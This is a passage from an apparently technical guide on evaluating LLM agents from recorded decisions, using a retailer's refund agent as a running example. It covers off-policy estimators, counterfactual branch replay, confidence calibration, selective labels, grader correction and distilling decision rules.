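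The problem is far worse with written text, because there are countless ways to word a reply or a search query. *The Replay Gap* (2026) observes that the old model assigns almost no probability to most of what a new model would write, so the overlap condition fails.

An operator can reduce the difficulty by evaluating only a few broad choices, such as whether to pay, and ignoring how the response is worded. This works only if the wording has little effect on the outcome. For example, a blunt refusal and a polite one count as the same action, but they may lead to different complaints.

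### Broad choices in a health-coaching pilot

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies this approach to a health coach built on a language model. The paper describes each reply by two choices: which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it wrote briefly or in detail. Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its replies.

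The coach's software had not recorded propensities, so the researchers trained a model to estimate them from the conversation and the user's characteristics. They capped the weights at 50 and treated every reply as a separate decision, which leaves out each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, but the intervals overlapped. Never using a tool scored slightly better on user satisfaction, and better on an unweighted score for tool results and engagement (0.328 against 0.229). Always using a tool came out ahead only in the combined score, which gave tool results more weight for users who knew more about health, so the ranking depended on how the researchers weighted the outcomes.

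The estimates also differed widely between users, which the average did not show. The estimates for always using a tool were lower on both measures for people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, and higher on both for people with high literacy but low confidence. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member, so these differences may reflect individual tastes. Ozolcer and Bae present the results as early findings. The retailer should still report results by group, since a new model could improve the average while wrongly refusing more refunds to one kind of customer.

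### Simulating what the new agent would see

Another approach avoids the weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the environment, or world model, on the old agent's records. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the task ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many such runs. The world model generates each observation as a whole in numerical form, instead of word by word, so an early wrong word can't distort the rest. Errors can still build up from one step to the next.

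The researchers tested the method on four simulated environments, including a shop and a set of household tasks. They made weaker versions of each agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones, then checked whether the world model ranked the versions correctly. The average rank correlation with the true results was 0.82, where 1 means the same order. Inverse-propensity weighting scored −0.61, even with the old model's exact probabilities. Path weights in these tests spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

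The ranking test was fairly easy, because an agent that acts at random half the time is obviously worse than one that never does. Telling two good models apart is harder. Five of the six comparisons also had only five versions to rank, and for one of them the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. In that comparison an older method did better, with 0.82 against 0.67. The retailer also can't get the number of frauds from a correct ranking, because the world model's predicted rewards could all be too high.

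### Weighting replies by similarity

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace the probability ratios with a measure of similarity in meaning. They start with replies from an old model that people have rated and replies from a new model that nobody has. Software converts every reply into a list of numbers so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. It then chooses weights that make the rated replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible, using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The estimate is

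V̂ = (1/N) Σ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σ wᵢ × (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ))

The first term is the average score that automatic judges give the N new replies. The second corrects that average using the judges' errors on the old replies, so the formula has the doubly robust form but needs no propensities.

The new method estimated how often people would prefer a model's replies to those of its opponents. On Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human preference votes, its average error for GPT-4 was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator that used estimated ratios. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the errors were 1.0 and 6.5 points. The advantage was less certain on another benchmark, where the new method's error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10.3 points but varied widely between runs, while the doubly robust estimator's was 12.5 and varied little. With a simpler measure of similarity based on word counts, the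 new method did worse in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

These were single replies from older models, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Similarity in meaning can also mislead when a small difference matters. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts that differ only by a "not" may lie close together, as "we will refund you" and "we will not refund you" might. The retailer could use the method to estimate how customers would rate a new model's explanations, but not how many of the refused refunds were fraudulent, because the rated examples contain no outcomes for those refunds.

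### Running both branches

When an operator can restore the agent's surroundings, it can observe the result of an alternative decision instead of inferring it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses what amounts to counterfactual branch replay to train agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. The procedure for one decision is as follows.

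1. The software saves the state of the tools just before the agent acts.
2. It restores that state twice. In one branch it carries out the action the agent chose, and in the other an alternative.
3. The same unchanged agent finishes both branches.
4. The difference between the two final scores, D, measures how much the choice was worth.

The software picks the alternative using only what came before the decision. If it also used the agent's choice, it might pick a weak alternative to a bad action and make that action look good.

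Running two branches for every decision would be expensive, so a predictor first estimates the difference as d. The software then replays the decision with a known probability q and calculates

Δ̂ = d + (S / q) × (D − d)

where S is 1 if it replayed the decision and 0 if it didn't. This is the doubly robust idea again, with the random choice of which decisions to replay taking the place of randomised release. For example, suppose the refund agent asks for a delivery photograph, the predictor values that step at 0.2, and q is 0.25. If the true difference is 1, the estimate is 0.2 when there is no replay and 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 when there is. The average over many draws is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which is correct, although neither estimate is close to 1 on its own. The variance is

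σ² / q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²

where Δ is the true average difference and σ² is the variance of D between replays. A better predictor reduces only the second term, so some noise remains even when the predictions are perfect.

Meng and colleagues first tested the estimates on 2,000 decisions whose true values they could calculate. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116, and adding replays cut it to 0.067. Choosing decisions for replay uniformly at random gave a slightly lower typical error, 0.065, but the method's own way of choosing them reduced the error in the training signal by a further 7%.

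An agent trained with propensity correction from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, got 56.7% right on HotpotQA and 36.8% on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several linked facts. An answer counted as correct only if it also cited the complete evidence. A baseline with the same access to replays but no propensity correction scored 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points lower.

The corrected method did not do best in every test. Another method, C3, which also runs alternative branches, scored 52.4% against 52.2% on a third set of questions, and its answers overlapped more with the accepted answers on all three sets. When Meng and colleagues gave the corrected method and an uncorrected one identical records for a single training update, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. At the largest computing budget they could compare on MuSiQue, both C3 and uniform replay did better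 than the corrected method. When a fifth of the checking tool's labels were wrong, the corrected method's advantage over the baseline almost disappeared, at 30.2% against 30.1%.

In the experiments, the researchers could restore the document search exactly and knew the right answer to every question. A refund agent has neither advantage. The retailer could branch a case in a copy of its order database to see whether asking for the photograph changes the agent's proposal. But it can't rerun the customer's side of the case to find out whether a refund it refused would have been honest, so it still needs randomised release for the payment itself.

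## Calibrating judgement against outcomes

The retailer can also use its recorded outcomes to check how well people and software judged the cases they decided. The result affects everyday decisions, such as whether to review a refund. Suppose the retailer's agent estimates a 5% risk of fraud for a $100 refund, and a human review costs $3. The expected loss is $5, so a review looks worthwhile. If only 2% of refunds with that rating turn out to be fraudulent, the expected loss is $2, and the review costs more than it saves.

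### Whose judgement can be calibrated

The simplest judgement to check against outcomes is the agent's own stated confidence that a refund is genuine. The retailer can check the governing layer's risk scores in the same way, once it knows which event they are supposed to predict. Kaptein and colleagues' policy scores are meant to predict violations, so the retailer needs to compare them with violations that an auditor has confirmed, not with fraud reports. It can check an automated grader against a person's reading of the same conversation.

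Human reviewers rarely give probabilities. If they only approve or stop refunds, the retailer can count how often each kind of ruling was right. If it also asks them to mark each ruling "fairly sure" or "certain", it can check how often the rulings at each level of confidence were right.

### Comparing stated confidence with outcomes

The retailer first defines the outcome and how long to wait for it, such as a fraud report within 90 days of payment. For the month's 7,600 paid refunds, it joins each outcome to its record by refund number and groups the records by the confidence the agent stated. It then compares that confidence with the share of refunds in each group that were genuine.

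| Stated confidence that the refund is genuine | Paid refunds | Fraudulent | Share genuine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.980 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 62 | 0.897 | 0.003 |

(The 600 refunds in the last row are not the 600 large refunds that reviewers let through, which included only 12 frauds.)

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

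ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share genuine_b − stated confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total number of cases. The retailer's error is (0 + 60 + 2) / 7,600 ≈ 0.008. Nearly all of it comes from the middle group, where the agent was too cautious. A perfectly calibrated agent would show an error of about 0.0025 by chance alone in a month with this many cases.

Agents often state many different values, so analysts sort them into bins, commonly ten of equal width. Those bins would put all the retailer's refunds in the one from 0.9 to 1.0, which would hide the problem at 0.95.

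Calibration error can also be measured for estimated propensities. In the health-coaching pilot, the model that Ozolcer and Bae used to estimate propensities had a calibration error of 0.157 for the coach's choice of tool and 0.050 for its choice of style. If a true propensity were 0.40 and the estimate were 0.157 too low, the record's inverse-propensity weight would be 4.1 instead of 2.5.

A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast useful. An agent that stated 0.98 for every refund would have an error of zero, because 98% of the paid refunds were genuine, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which refunds to review. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a genuine refund and 0 for a fraud:

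Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score for a case is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when the stated confidence c equals p. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The retailer's agent scores 0.0192, against 0.0196 for a constant confidence of 0.98, so its confidence contains some information about which refunds are fraudulent, but not much.

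### Refitting and testing on later cases

The obvious correction is to read a stated 0.95 as 0.98. This is certain to improve calibration for the month the retailer derived it from, so it needs to be tested on the next month's data.

In *Pitwall*, Santillana (2026) followed this procedure with a system that forecasts Formula 1 races by simulating each one 2,000 times. Santillana tuned its probabilities on 126 races from 2018 to 2024, then tested them on races from 2025 and 2026, where the Brier score was 0.0745. A new model of overtaking predicted individual passes better than a simple baseline (0.0275 against 0.0298), but when Santillana added it to the simulator and retuned everything, the race forecasts became slightly worse (0.0757 against 0.0745).

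Better probabilities also didn't always produce better advice. Correcting the estimated speed of each tyre type fixed some absurd pit-stop recommendations but worsened the forecasts of finishing order, so Santillana used the correction for recommendations but not for probabilities. The retailer could face a similar choice. The Brier score covers every refund, but the decision to review one depends mainly on accuracy near the review threshold, so the retailer should test both.

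### Refunds with no outcome

The 7,600 refunds leave out the 400 that reviewers stopped. Suppose the agent had stated 0.99 for all 400. Since 100 of them were fraudulent, adding them brings the 0.99 group to 5,400 refunds and 150 frauds, and the group's true accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.972. The calibration error rises from 0.008 to (96 + 60 + 2) / 8,000 ≈ 0.020. The Brier score rises to 0.0305, which is no better than stating the average probability for every refund.

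The selective labels problem arises when an outcome becomes known only if someone takes a certain decision. If reviewers can stop refunds that an agent has approved, the outcome is known only for the refunds they let through. This distorts calibration more than an ordinary gap in the data would, because reviewers stop the refunds they suspect are fraudulent. The more of the agent's mistakes they catch, the better calibrated the agent looks on the refunds that remain.

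*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, used American bail decisions to name the problem that a decision can determine whether its outcome is observed. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if it releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that whether the defendant pays the bail a judge sets is a second decision that can hide the outcome. Similarly, a bank sees repayment or default only on loans it makes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds the example of hiring, where an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed.

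D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment data to check who was right when a model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but it had no such data when the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused. It could therefore measure how a stricter model would do, but not what it would gain or lose by lending to more people.

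### Ways around the missing outcomes

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release far more defendants than others. Suppose the retailer randomly assigns its 1,000 large refunds equally between two reviewers, and the lenient one stops 100 while the strict one stops 300. A model can pick out the 200 riskiest of the 400 refunds that the lenient reviewer paid. That leaves 200 with known outcomes, the same number that the strict reviewer paid from an equally risky group on average, so the retailer can compare the two fraud counts. With only 12 frauds among the month's 600 reviewed payments, it would need many months of records to see a difference. The retailer also can't use this method to assess the 100 refunds that even the lenient reviewer stopped.

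D'Amour's article comments on a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which relies on a randomised trial. For example, half of the large refunds could go to reviewers who see the agent's confidence and half to reviewers who don't.

| | Refunds reviewed | Paid | Frauds among those paid | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who see the agent's confidence | 500 | 320 | 4 | 180 |
| Reviewers who do not | 500 | 280 | 8 | 220 |

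Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of frauds. The first group paid four fewer, so it must have stopped about four more. It also stopped 40 fewer refunds in total, which means it stopped about 44 fewer refunds to honest customers. The retailer can work this out without learning the outcome of any stopped refund. The calculation assumes that a refund's outcome depends only on whether the retailer pays it, and not on how the reviewer reached the decision.

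A trial of this kind compares two ways of using human reviewers. D'Amour explains that the data can only put limits on how well a model would perform alone, and the range between them grows with the share of cases that people refused and the model would accept. The same is true of calibration. From its records alone, the retailer can tell only that the true accuracy of the 0.99 group is between 0.917, if all 400 stopped refunds were fraudulent, and 0.991, if none were. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that using outcomes from both arms of a trial gives a narrower range than using either arm alone.

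Other methods fill the gap with assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimate and also adjusts for a move to a new population with no observed outcomes. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome, but often they don't. A judge sees the defendant in court, and a refund reviewer may notice something odd in a photograph without writing it down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers used information missing from the data, researchers can generally only narrow the range of possible answers.

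Experts can also estimate what would have happened in cases where the outcome is unknown. According to the survey of earlier work in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), De-Arteaga and colleagues assumed a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently rejected a case. If the retailer did this, any prejudice its reviewers share would look like evidence of fraud. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more careful approach to patients who die after doctors withdraw life support following a cardiac arrest, where nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers score predictions against real outcomes where these are certain and against doctors' estimates where they are not, and they keep the two sets separate.

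*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that guessing the outcomes of rejected loan applications and adding them to the training data helped only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. Randomised release, where the retailer can afford it, needs fewer assumptions than any of these methods.

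### Confidence over many steps

An agent may state its confidence at every step, but the outcome is for the whole task. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any error makes the task fail, it succeeds about 90% of the time. In practice, agents can often recover from errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one failed step need not decide the result, since an agent that looks up the wrong order may notice and try again. It may also be unclear until later whether a step succeeded.

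*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests using the last, the average or the lowest step confidence as the figure for the whole task. If the refund agent states 0.99, 0.70 and 0.97 over three steps, the three methods give 0.97, 0.89 and 0.70. The lowest makes sense when one bad step ruins the task, and the last when the agent can recover. In the experiments, one technique had the lowest calibration error because it reduced overconfidence, while another, which made the agent reflect when it was unsure, had the lowest Brier score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the token probabilities of the entire run, because the final action alone leaves out the steps that led to it.

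Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to predict the final outcome directly. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step it stated a probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, each step received a reward based on 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The squared term is the Brier score, so the agent got the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success.

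Four versions of the training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that most attempts fail. Before training, its average confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had a Brier score of 0.054, so the weakest version did no better.

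A better test is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Among the first three steps of each attempt, 49% of the tenth in which the agent was most confident belonged to successful attempts before training, and 56% to 66% did afterwards. Overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. The agent improved at recognising which tasks were hard. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four versions met the preset standard for improvement. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones early on, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

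Evaluators can easily mistake the effect of run length for foresight. Failed attempts tend to be long, so over a whole run in ALFWorld, counting the steps separated success from failure at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did. A retailer testing an agent on long disputes should therefore compare confidence at the same point in each case. An agent like Hathidara's might help the retailer send difficult requests to a person at the start, but it would be less useful for spotting a routine request that was going wrong.

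### Calibrating automated graders

Automated graders can read every conversation, while people have time for only a few. The retailer can use a small set of human readings to correct the grader's total. Suppose the grader flags 500 of the month's 10,000 conversations because it judges that the agent promised a refund it had not yet submitted. A person reads 100 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and confirms 70. The same person reads 200 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and finds one false promise that the grader missed. The corrected estimate is

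500 × 0.70 + 9,500 × 0.005 ≈ 398

Without the 200 unflagged conversations, the retailer would know that 30% of the flags were wrong but not how many false promises the grader had missed. Those conversations are also the main source of uncertainty, because the single miss found among them represents nearly 48 conversations, and a 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 1 to 260. Reading more unflagged conversations would improve the estimate far more than reading more flagged ones.

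Xiang and colleagues' method for weighting replies by similarity corrects its automatic judges in much the same way, and both methods use human opinion as the standard. If the retailer wants the grader to predict whether customers will complain, it should compare the scores with actual complaints, which may depend on things that neither the grader nor the human reader took into account.

### How often human overrides are right

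Companies often justify human review by pointing to cases in which people corrected a machine. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites a study in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. According to DOTmed, a trade publication, the study covered 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Specialists reviewed the cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. They did so in 85.6% of the cases that only the AI had flagged and 89.8% of those that only the radiologist had. The AI missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

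These figures show whether the radiologist or the AI was usually right when they disagreed, but not how often either was right overall. If both missed a clot, the specialists did not review the scan. Outcomes are again missing for the cases that nobody had a reason to question.

Other hospitals and tools have produced very different results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) covers 3,316 patients with suspected clots and 95 disagreements between the radiologists and the AI. Re-reading showed that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and raised nine false alarms, while the AI had missed 23 and raised two, so the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 84% of 650 examinations, and the specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in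 all but two. The retailer can't use a figure from any of these studies. Its own reviewers were right in only a quarter of their stops.

Override rates also change over time and differ between people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans at one hospital system. In their first year with the AI, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust it or become less willing to question it. Some still rejected half of its flags years later, while others accepted nearly all. The retailer should therefore calculate its reviewers' accuracy separately for each person and period.

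Few outcomes were available to show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, only 1,375 had another within 30 days, and they were probably not typical patients. When a radiologist had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot before the second scan.

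### Late outcomes and imperfect substitutes

Fraud reports arrive weeks after payment, so a calibration check made too early will overstate how often decisions to pay were correct. If 60% of reports come within 30 days, the retailer will know of only about 91 of its 152 frauds by then. Refunds with a stated confidence of 0.90 will appear genuine 94% of the time, and the agent will look too cautious even though its stated confidence was almost exactly right. Leaving out refunds with no report would be worse. Customers and banks report frauds but don't confirm honest refunds, so the remaining cases would all be fraudulent.

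The simplest solution is to give every refund the same waiting period and leave out those that have not completed it. If the retailer needs an answer sooner, it can divide the early count by the share of reports that usually arrive in that time (91 / 0.60 ≈ 152). This estimate becomes unreliable if the reporting delay changes, for instance because a bank speeds up its complaints process.

A fraud report is also a stand-in for fraud, since some frauds go unnoticed and some reports are mistaken. Court risk tools that predict rearrest have the same problem, because police don't catch everyone who commits a crime and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes how a stand-in can combine with selective labels in child welfare, where agencies learn whether a child goes into foster care only in the cases they choose to investigate. If the retailer's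 investigators look mainly at new customers, they will find a larger share of the fraud in that group than in others, and an agent calibrated to their findings will overestimate how much riskier new customers are. Investigating a small random sample of paid refunds would show the actual difference in risk between new and existing customers.

### When the model changes

A correction fitted to one model can make the next model's confidence scores less accurate. Suppose the retailer installs a new model that is right 93% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.95. If the software still converts 0.95 to 0.98, the error grows from 0.02 to 0.05. A new prompt or a change in the kind of requests customers send can have the same effect. People also need to check the grader again, because a new model may make mistakes that the grader is worse at detecting.

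The retailer can make a first check of the new model without waiting months for new outcomes. It can run the model on old requests by mock replay and compare its stated confidence with the outcomes of the 7,600 refunds already paid. Those outcomes can be reused because whether a paid refund was fraudulent doesn't depend on which model recommended it. Human reviewers are harder to test this way, since a reviewer who has already ruled on a case can't judge it afresh. The replay covers only paid refunds, and next month's customers may differ from last month's.

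### Errors that the average hides

Even with complete outcomes, an agent can appear well calibrated overall while making large errors for particular groups. The 5,000 refunds with a stated confidence of 0.99 included 50 frauds, so the agent looked perfectly calibrated. But suppose 4,000 of them went to established customers and included 10 frauds, while 1,000 went to new customers and included 40. The correct confidence would then be 0.9975 for established customers and 0.96 for new ones. The agent would be overstating the risk fourfold for established customers and understating it fourfold for new ones, with the errors cancelling exactly in the overall figure.

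This objection is strong, because operators use the probability to decide individual cases, and people in the underestimated group do not benefit from the error in the other group. The remedy is to calculate calibration separately for each group, but the data quickly runs short. A group of 100 refunds with a true fraud rate of 2% has a 13% chance of containing no fraud at all. Someone who checks dozens of small groups will also find a few that look badly calibrated by chance. The retailer would do better to choose a few groups beforehand, such as new customers and expensive items, and confirm any problem in a later month before changing the agent's confidence for that group.

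### Whether agents use the outcomes they have stored

Some operators give the agent its past outcomes directly, in a memory it reads before each decision. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of which features of such a memory affect the agent's choices. The test changes one feature of the stored history, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent's next choice changes. One version swaps the scores, so that a successful action appears to have failed. Another moves each action, along with its score, to a different place in the list.

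In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra read 24 past results and chose among four ways of selecting data. Allowing for random variation between runs, swapping scores between records changed about 81% of its choices, while reordering the records with their scores intact changed none. It always chose the option with the highest average score in the history it was given, whether or not that history was correct. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, responded to the order of the records as well as their scores, changing about 15% of its choices when intact records were reordered.

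The swapped scores still affected the agent's results even when it could gather new evidence. In a planning task, Astra started from eight recorded trials, ran three experiments of its own and then submitted a design. Its designs scored an average of 0.618 with correct records and 0.359 with swapped scores, below the 0.443 of a random search that started from the same false records. In a code-repair task, swapped scores changed the agent's first choice of fix 60% of the time but its final choice only 17% of the time. Its score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

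Because Xu and colleagues built the histories so that different readings would lead to different choices, these rates don't show how often an ordinary data error would matter. They do make it more important to match each decision to the correct outcome. If an export attached fraud reports to the wrong refund numbers, a calibration table might look odd enough for an analyst to investigate, but an agent reading the same records would probably act on them. In another of the experiments, restoring the same log in a different order changed the agent's decisions, because the memory discarded its oldest entries and so kept different records. Before moving its records to a new system, the retailer can run the same requests with the old and new copies of the memory and check that the agent's proposals stay the same.

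## Distilling rules from recorded decisions

A refund agent repeatedly makes many of the same decisions, and the retailer pays for model calls each time. A distilled rule lets ordinary software make some of these decisions instead. One rule might be to pay any refund of up to $30 to the original card if the customer has had an account for at least a year.

Rules are fast and take little compute. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes a robot controller that takes about six millionths of a second to look up a rule and a median of 1.5 seconds to get an answer from a language model. People can also read a rule before it takes effect. The main drawback is that rules handle exceptions less well than a reviewer does. A rule that blocks every refund to a different card will block one for a customer whose old card has expired, whereas a reviewer could read the explanation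 and approve the refund.

### From records to an enforced rule

The retailer could distil a rule in eight steps.

1. It selects decisions whose outcomes are known, such as paid refunds that have completed the waiting period for fraud reports.
2. An analyst or a program looks for regularities. Across many records, Vispute and Kadam suggest asking which pattern of evidence most often precedes a wrong diagnosis. Recorded facts make better conditions than the agent's stated reasons, which may not have driven its decisions.
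3. Someone writes candidate rules, each with its conditions, its action and a destination for the cases it doesn't cover.
4. A person who knows the work reads each rule, along with some cases that fall just inside and just outside it.
5. The retailer replays the rule on later cases that played no part in writing it.
6. The software runs the rule on live requests and logs its verdicts, but the existing process still makes the decisions.
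7. The governing layer enforces the rule, at first for a small share of matching requests.
8. The retailer sets a date on which the rule lapses unless someone renews it.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the $30 rule matches 300 paid refunds and none was fraudulent. If the true fraud rate were p, the chance of seeing no fraud would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the fraud rate is about 1%. With n clean cases, the bound is roughly 3/n, so the retailer would need about 3,000 clean cases to bring it down to 0.1%.

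The calculation assumes that the retailer chose the rule before looking at these 300 cases. About 2% of all paid refunds are fraudulent, so a random group of 300 has only a 0.23% chance of containing no fraud. But if a program tried 1,000 useless rules, each matching a random 300 refunds, about two would still match no fraud. The fifth step therefore uses new cases.

The bound also applies only to requests like the ones that were paid. Suppose another 40 requests met the rule's conditions but the agent refused them, perhaps because of something in the customers' messages. The rule doesn't use these messages, so it would pay all 340. If all 40 were fraudulent, the fraud rate would be nearly 12%. The retailer could look for a condition that separates the 40 from the rest, or use randomised release to find out how many are genuine.

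### Agreement with past decisions is not correctness

Fidelity is how often a rule gives the same answer as the decisions it came from. As with replay, agreement with the record doesn't make a decision right. As an example, we can compare three rules for the 1,000 large refunds that went to reviewers, assuming that the reviewers stopped 120 refunds to a different card and that 80 of those were fraudulent.

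| Rule | Fidelity to the reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every reviewer's verdict | 100% | 68.8% |
| Stop only refunds to a different card | 72% | 92.8% |
| Stop nothing | 60% | 88.8% |

The perfect copy of the reviewers' decisions is the least accurate because it repeats their 300 wrong stops. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because paying a fraudulent refund may cost more than delaying an honest one. The retailer could fill in only the fidelity column from its ordinary records.

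Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved that the gap between how closely a student copies its teacher and how much reward it earns can be extreme. Their example is a line of positions with a large reward just off the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down to collect the large reward. With a horizon of 300 steps, a student that always goes left copies every move except that last step and scores 0, while a student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere and scores more than 299 out of 300.

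### Fitting a decision tree to a model's decisions

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, such as whether the refund is above $200, that leads to a decision. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, trains a tree to imitate a neural network, giving the most weight to situations where a mistake would have serious consequences.

1. The network plays a number of games, and the software records each situation and the network's action.
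2. The software draws a training sample from these records, choosing each situation s in proportion to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the total reward the network expects from that point, and Q(s, a) is what it would expect after taking action a first. The difference is the cost of the worst possible move.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays the next games, and the network labels every situation the tree gets into with the action it would have taken. The software adds these to the records and returns to the second step.
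5. After a set number of rounds, the software keeps the tree that performs best.

The fourth step matters because a tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network never reached. In the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. An earlier method that counted all disagreements equally needed 7,967 nodes.

Small trees are also easier to check. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but a program that checked all possible starting positions found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers added one node to the tree, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the tree could never lose. That proof required an exact model of the game, and the retailer has no such model of its customers. The retailer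 could still check a refund tree for simpler properties, such as whether any branch pays more than $200 without a reviewer's approval.

Ceder and colleagues apply the idea to a language model that helps a simulated warehouse robot when it gets stuck. Every two seconds, the system chooses whether to plan a new route, wait, call a person, do nothing or take one of a few other actions. If its tree of stored rules has a trusted rule for the situation, the system follows it. Otherwise, it queries the model, GPT-6 Luna, and stores the answer as a new rule. A rule counts as trusted once the model has given the same answer in at least two runs. When the model's answer contradicts a rule, the software splits the rule at the first recorded feature that differs between the two situations.

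The model soon gave the tree a rule to wait whenever a pedestrian was in the way. In many cases the robot would have got through just as quickly without waiting, but the rule appeared to work because the pedestrian nearly always walked on and the robot then made progress. The researchers identified the unnecessary waits by replaying each run with "do nothing" in place of the chosen action. They labelled an action needed if the robot then failed or arrived clearly later, unnecessary if it made no difference, and harmful if the robot did better without it. A rule was retired once ten of its actions had proved unnecessary or harmful and at most one had been needed, which happened to the waiting rule at the sixth run.

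The full method handled an average of 198 of 200 training layouts correctly, and distillation alone handled 192. On 100 new layouts the gap was smaller, at 94.7 correct to 92, and simple handwritten rules got 95. The model also tended to generate the retired rule again when prompted with the same situation. The retailer can't rerun its customers' behavior in this way, but it can learn from the waiting rule. If the agent always asks for a photograph and most of those refund claims turn out to be genuine, that doesn't show the photograph was needed.

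In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) use past conversations without copying the agent's choices. Their software reduces each conversation to a few facts, which together form a state. It estimates how often each action leads to each result and how much effort the action takes, then calculates the way to proceed from every state with the least effort. In one example, a phone customer may have up to three faults. Across eight past cases, the first fault occurred six times and the other two four times each. Checking for the first or second takes one customer turn, and checking for the third takes two. The chance of finding a fault per turn is therefore 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Checking in that order takes 21 turns over the eight cases, while the other five orders take between 22 and 30.

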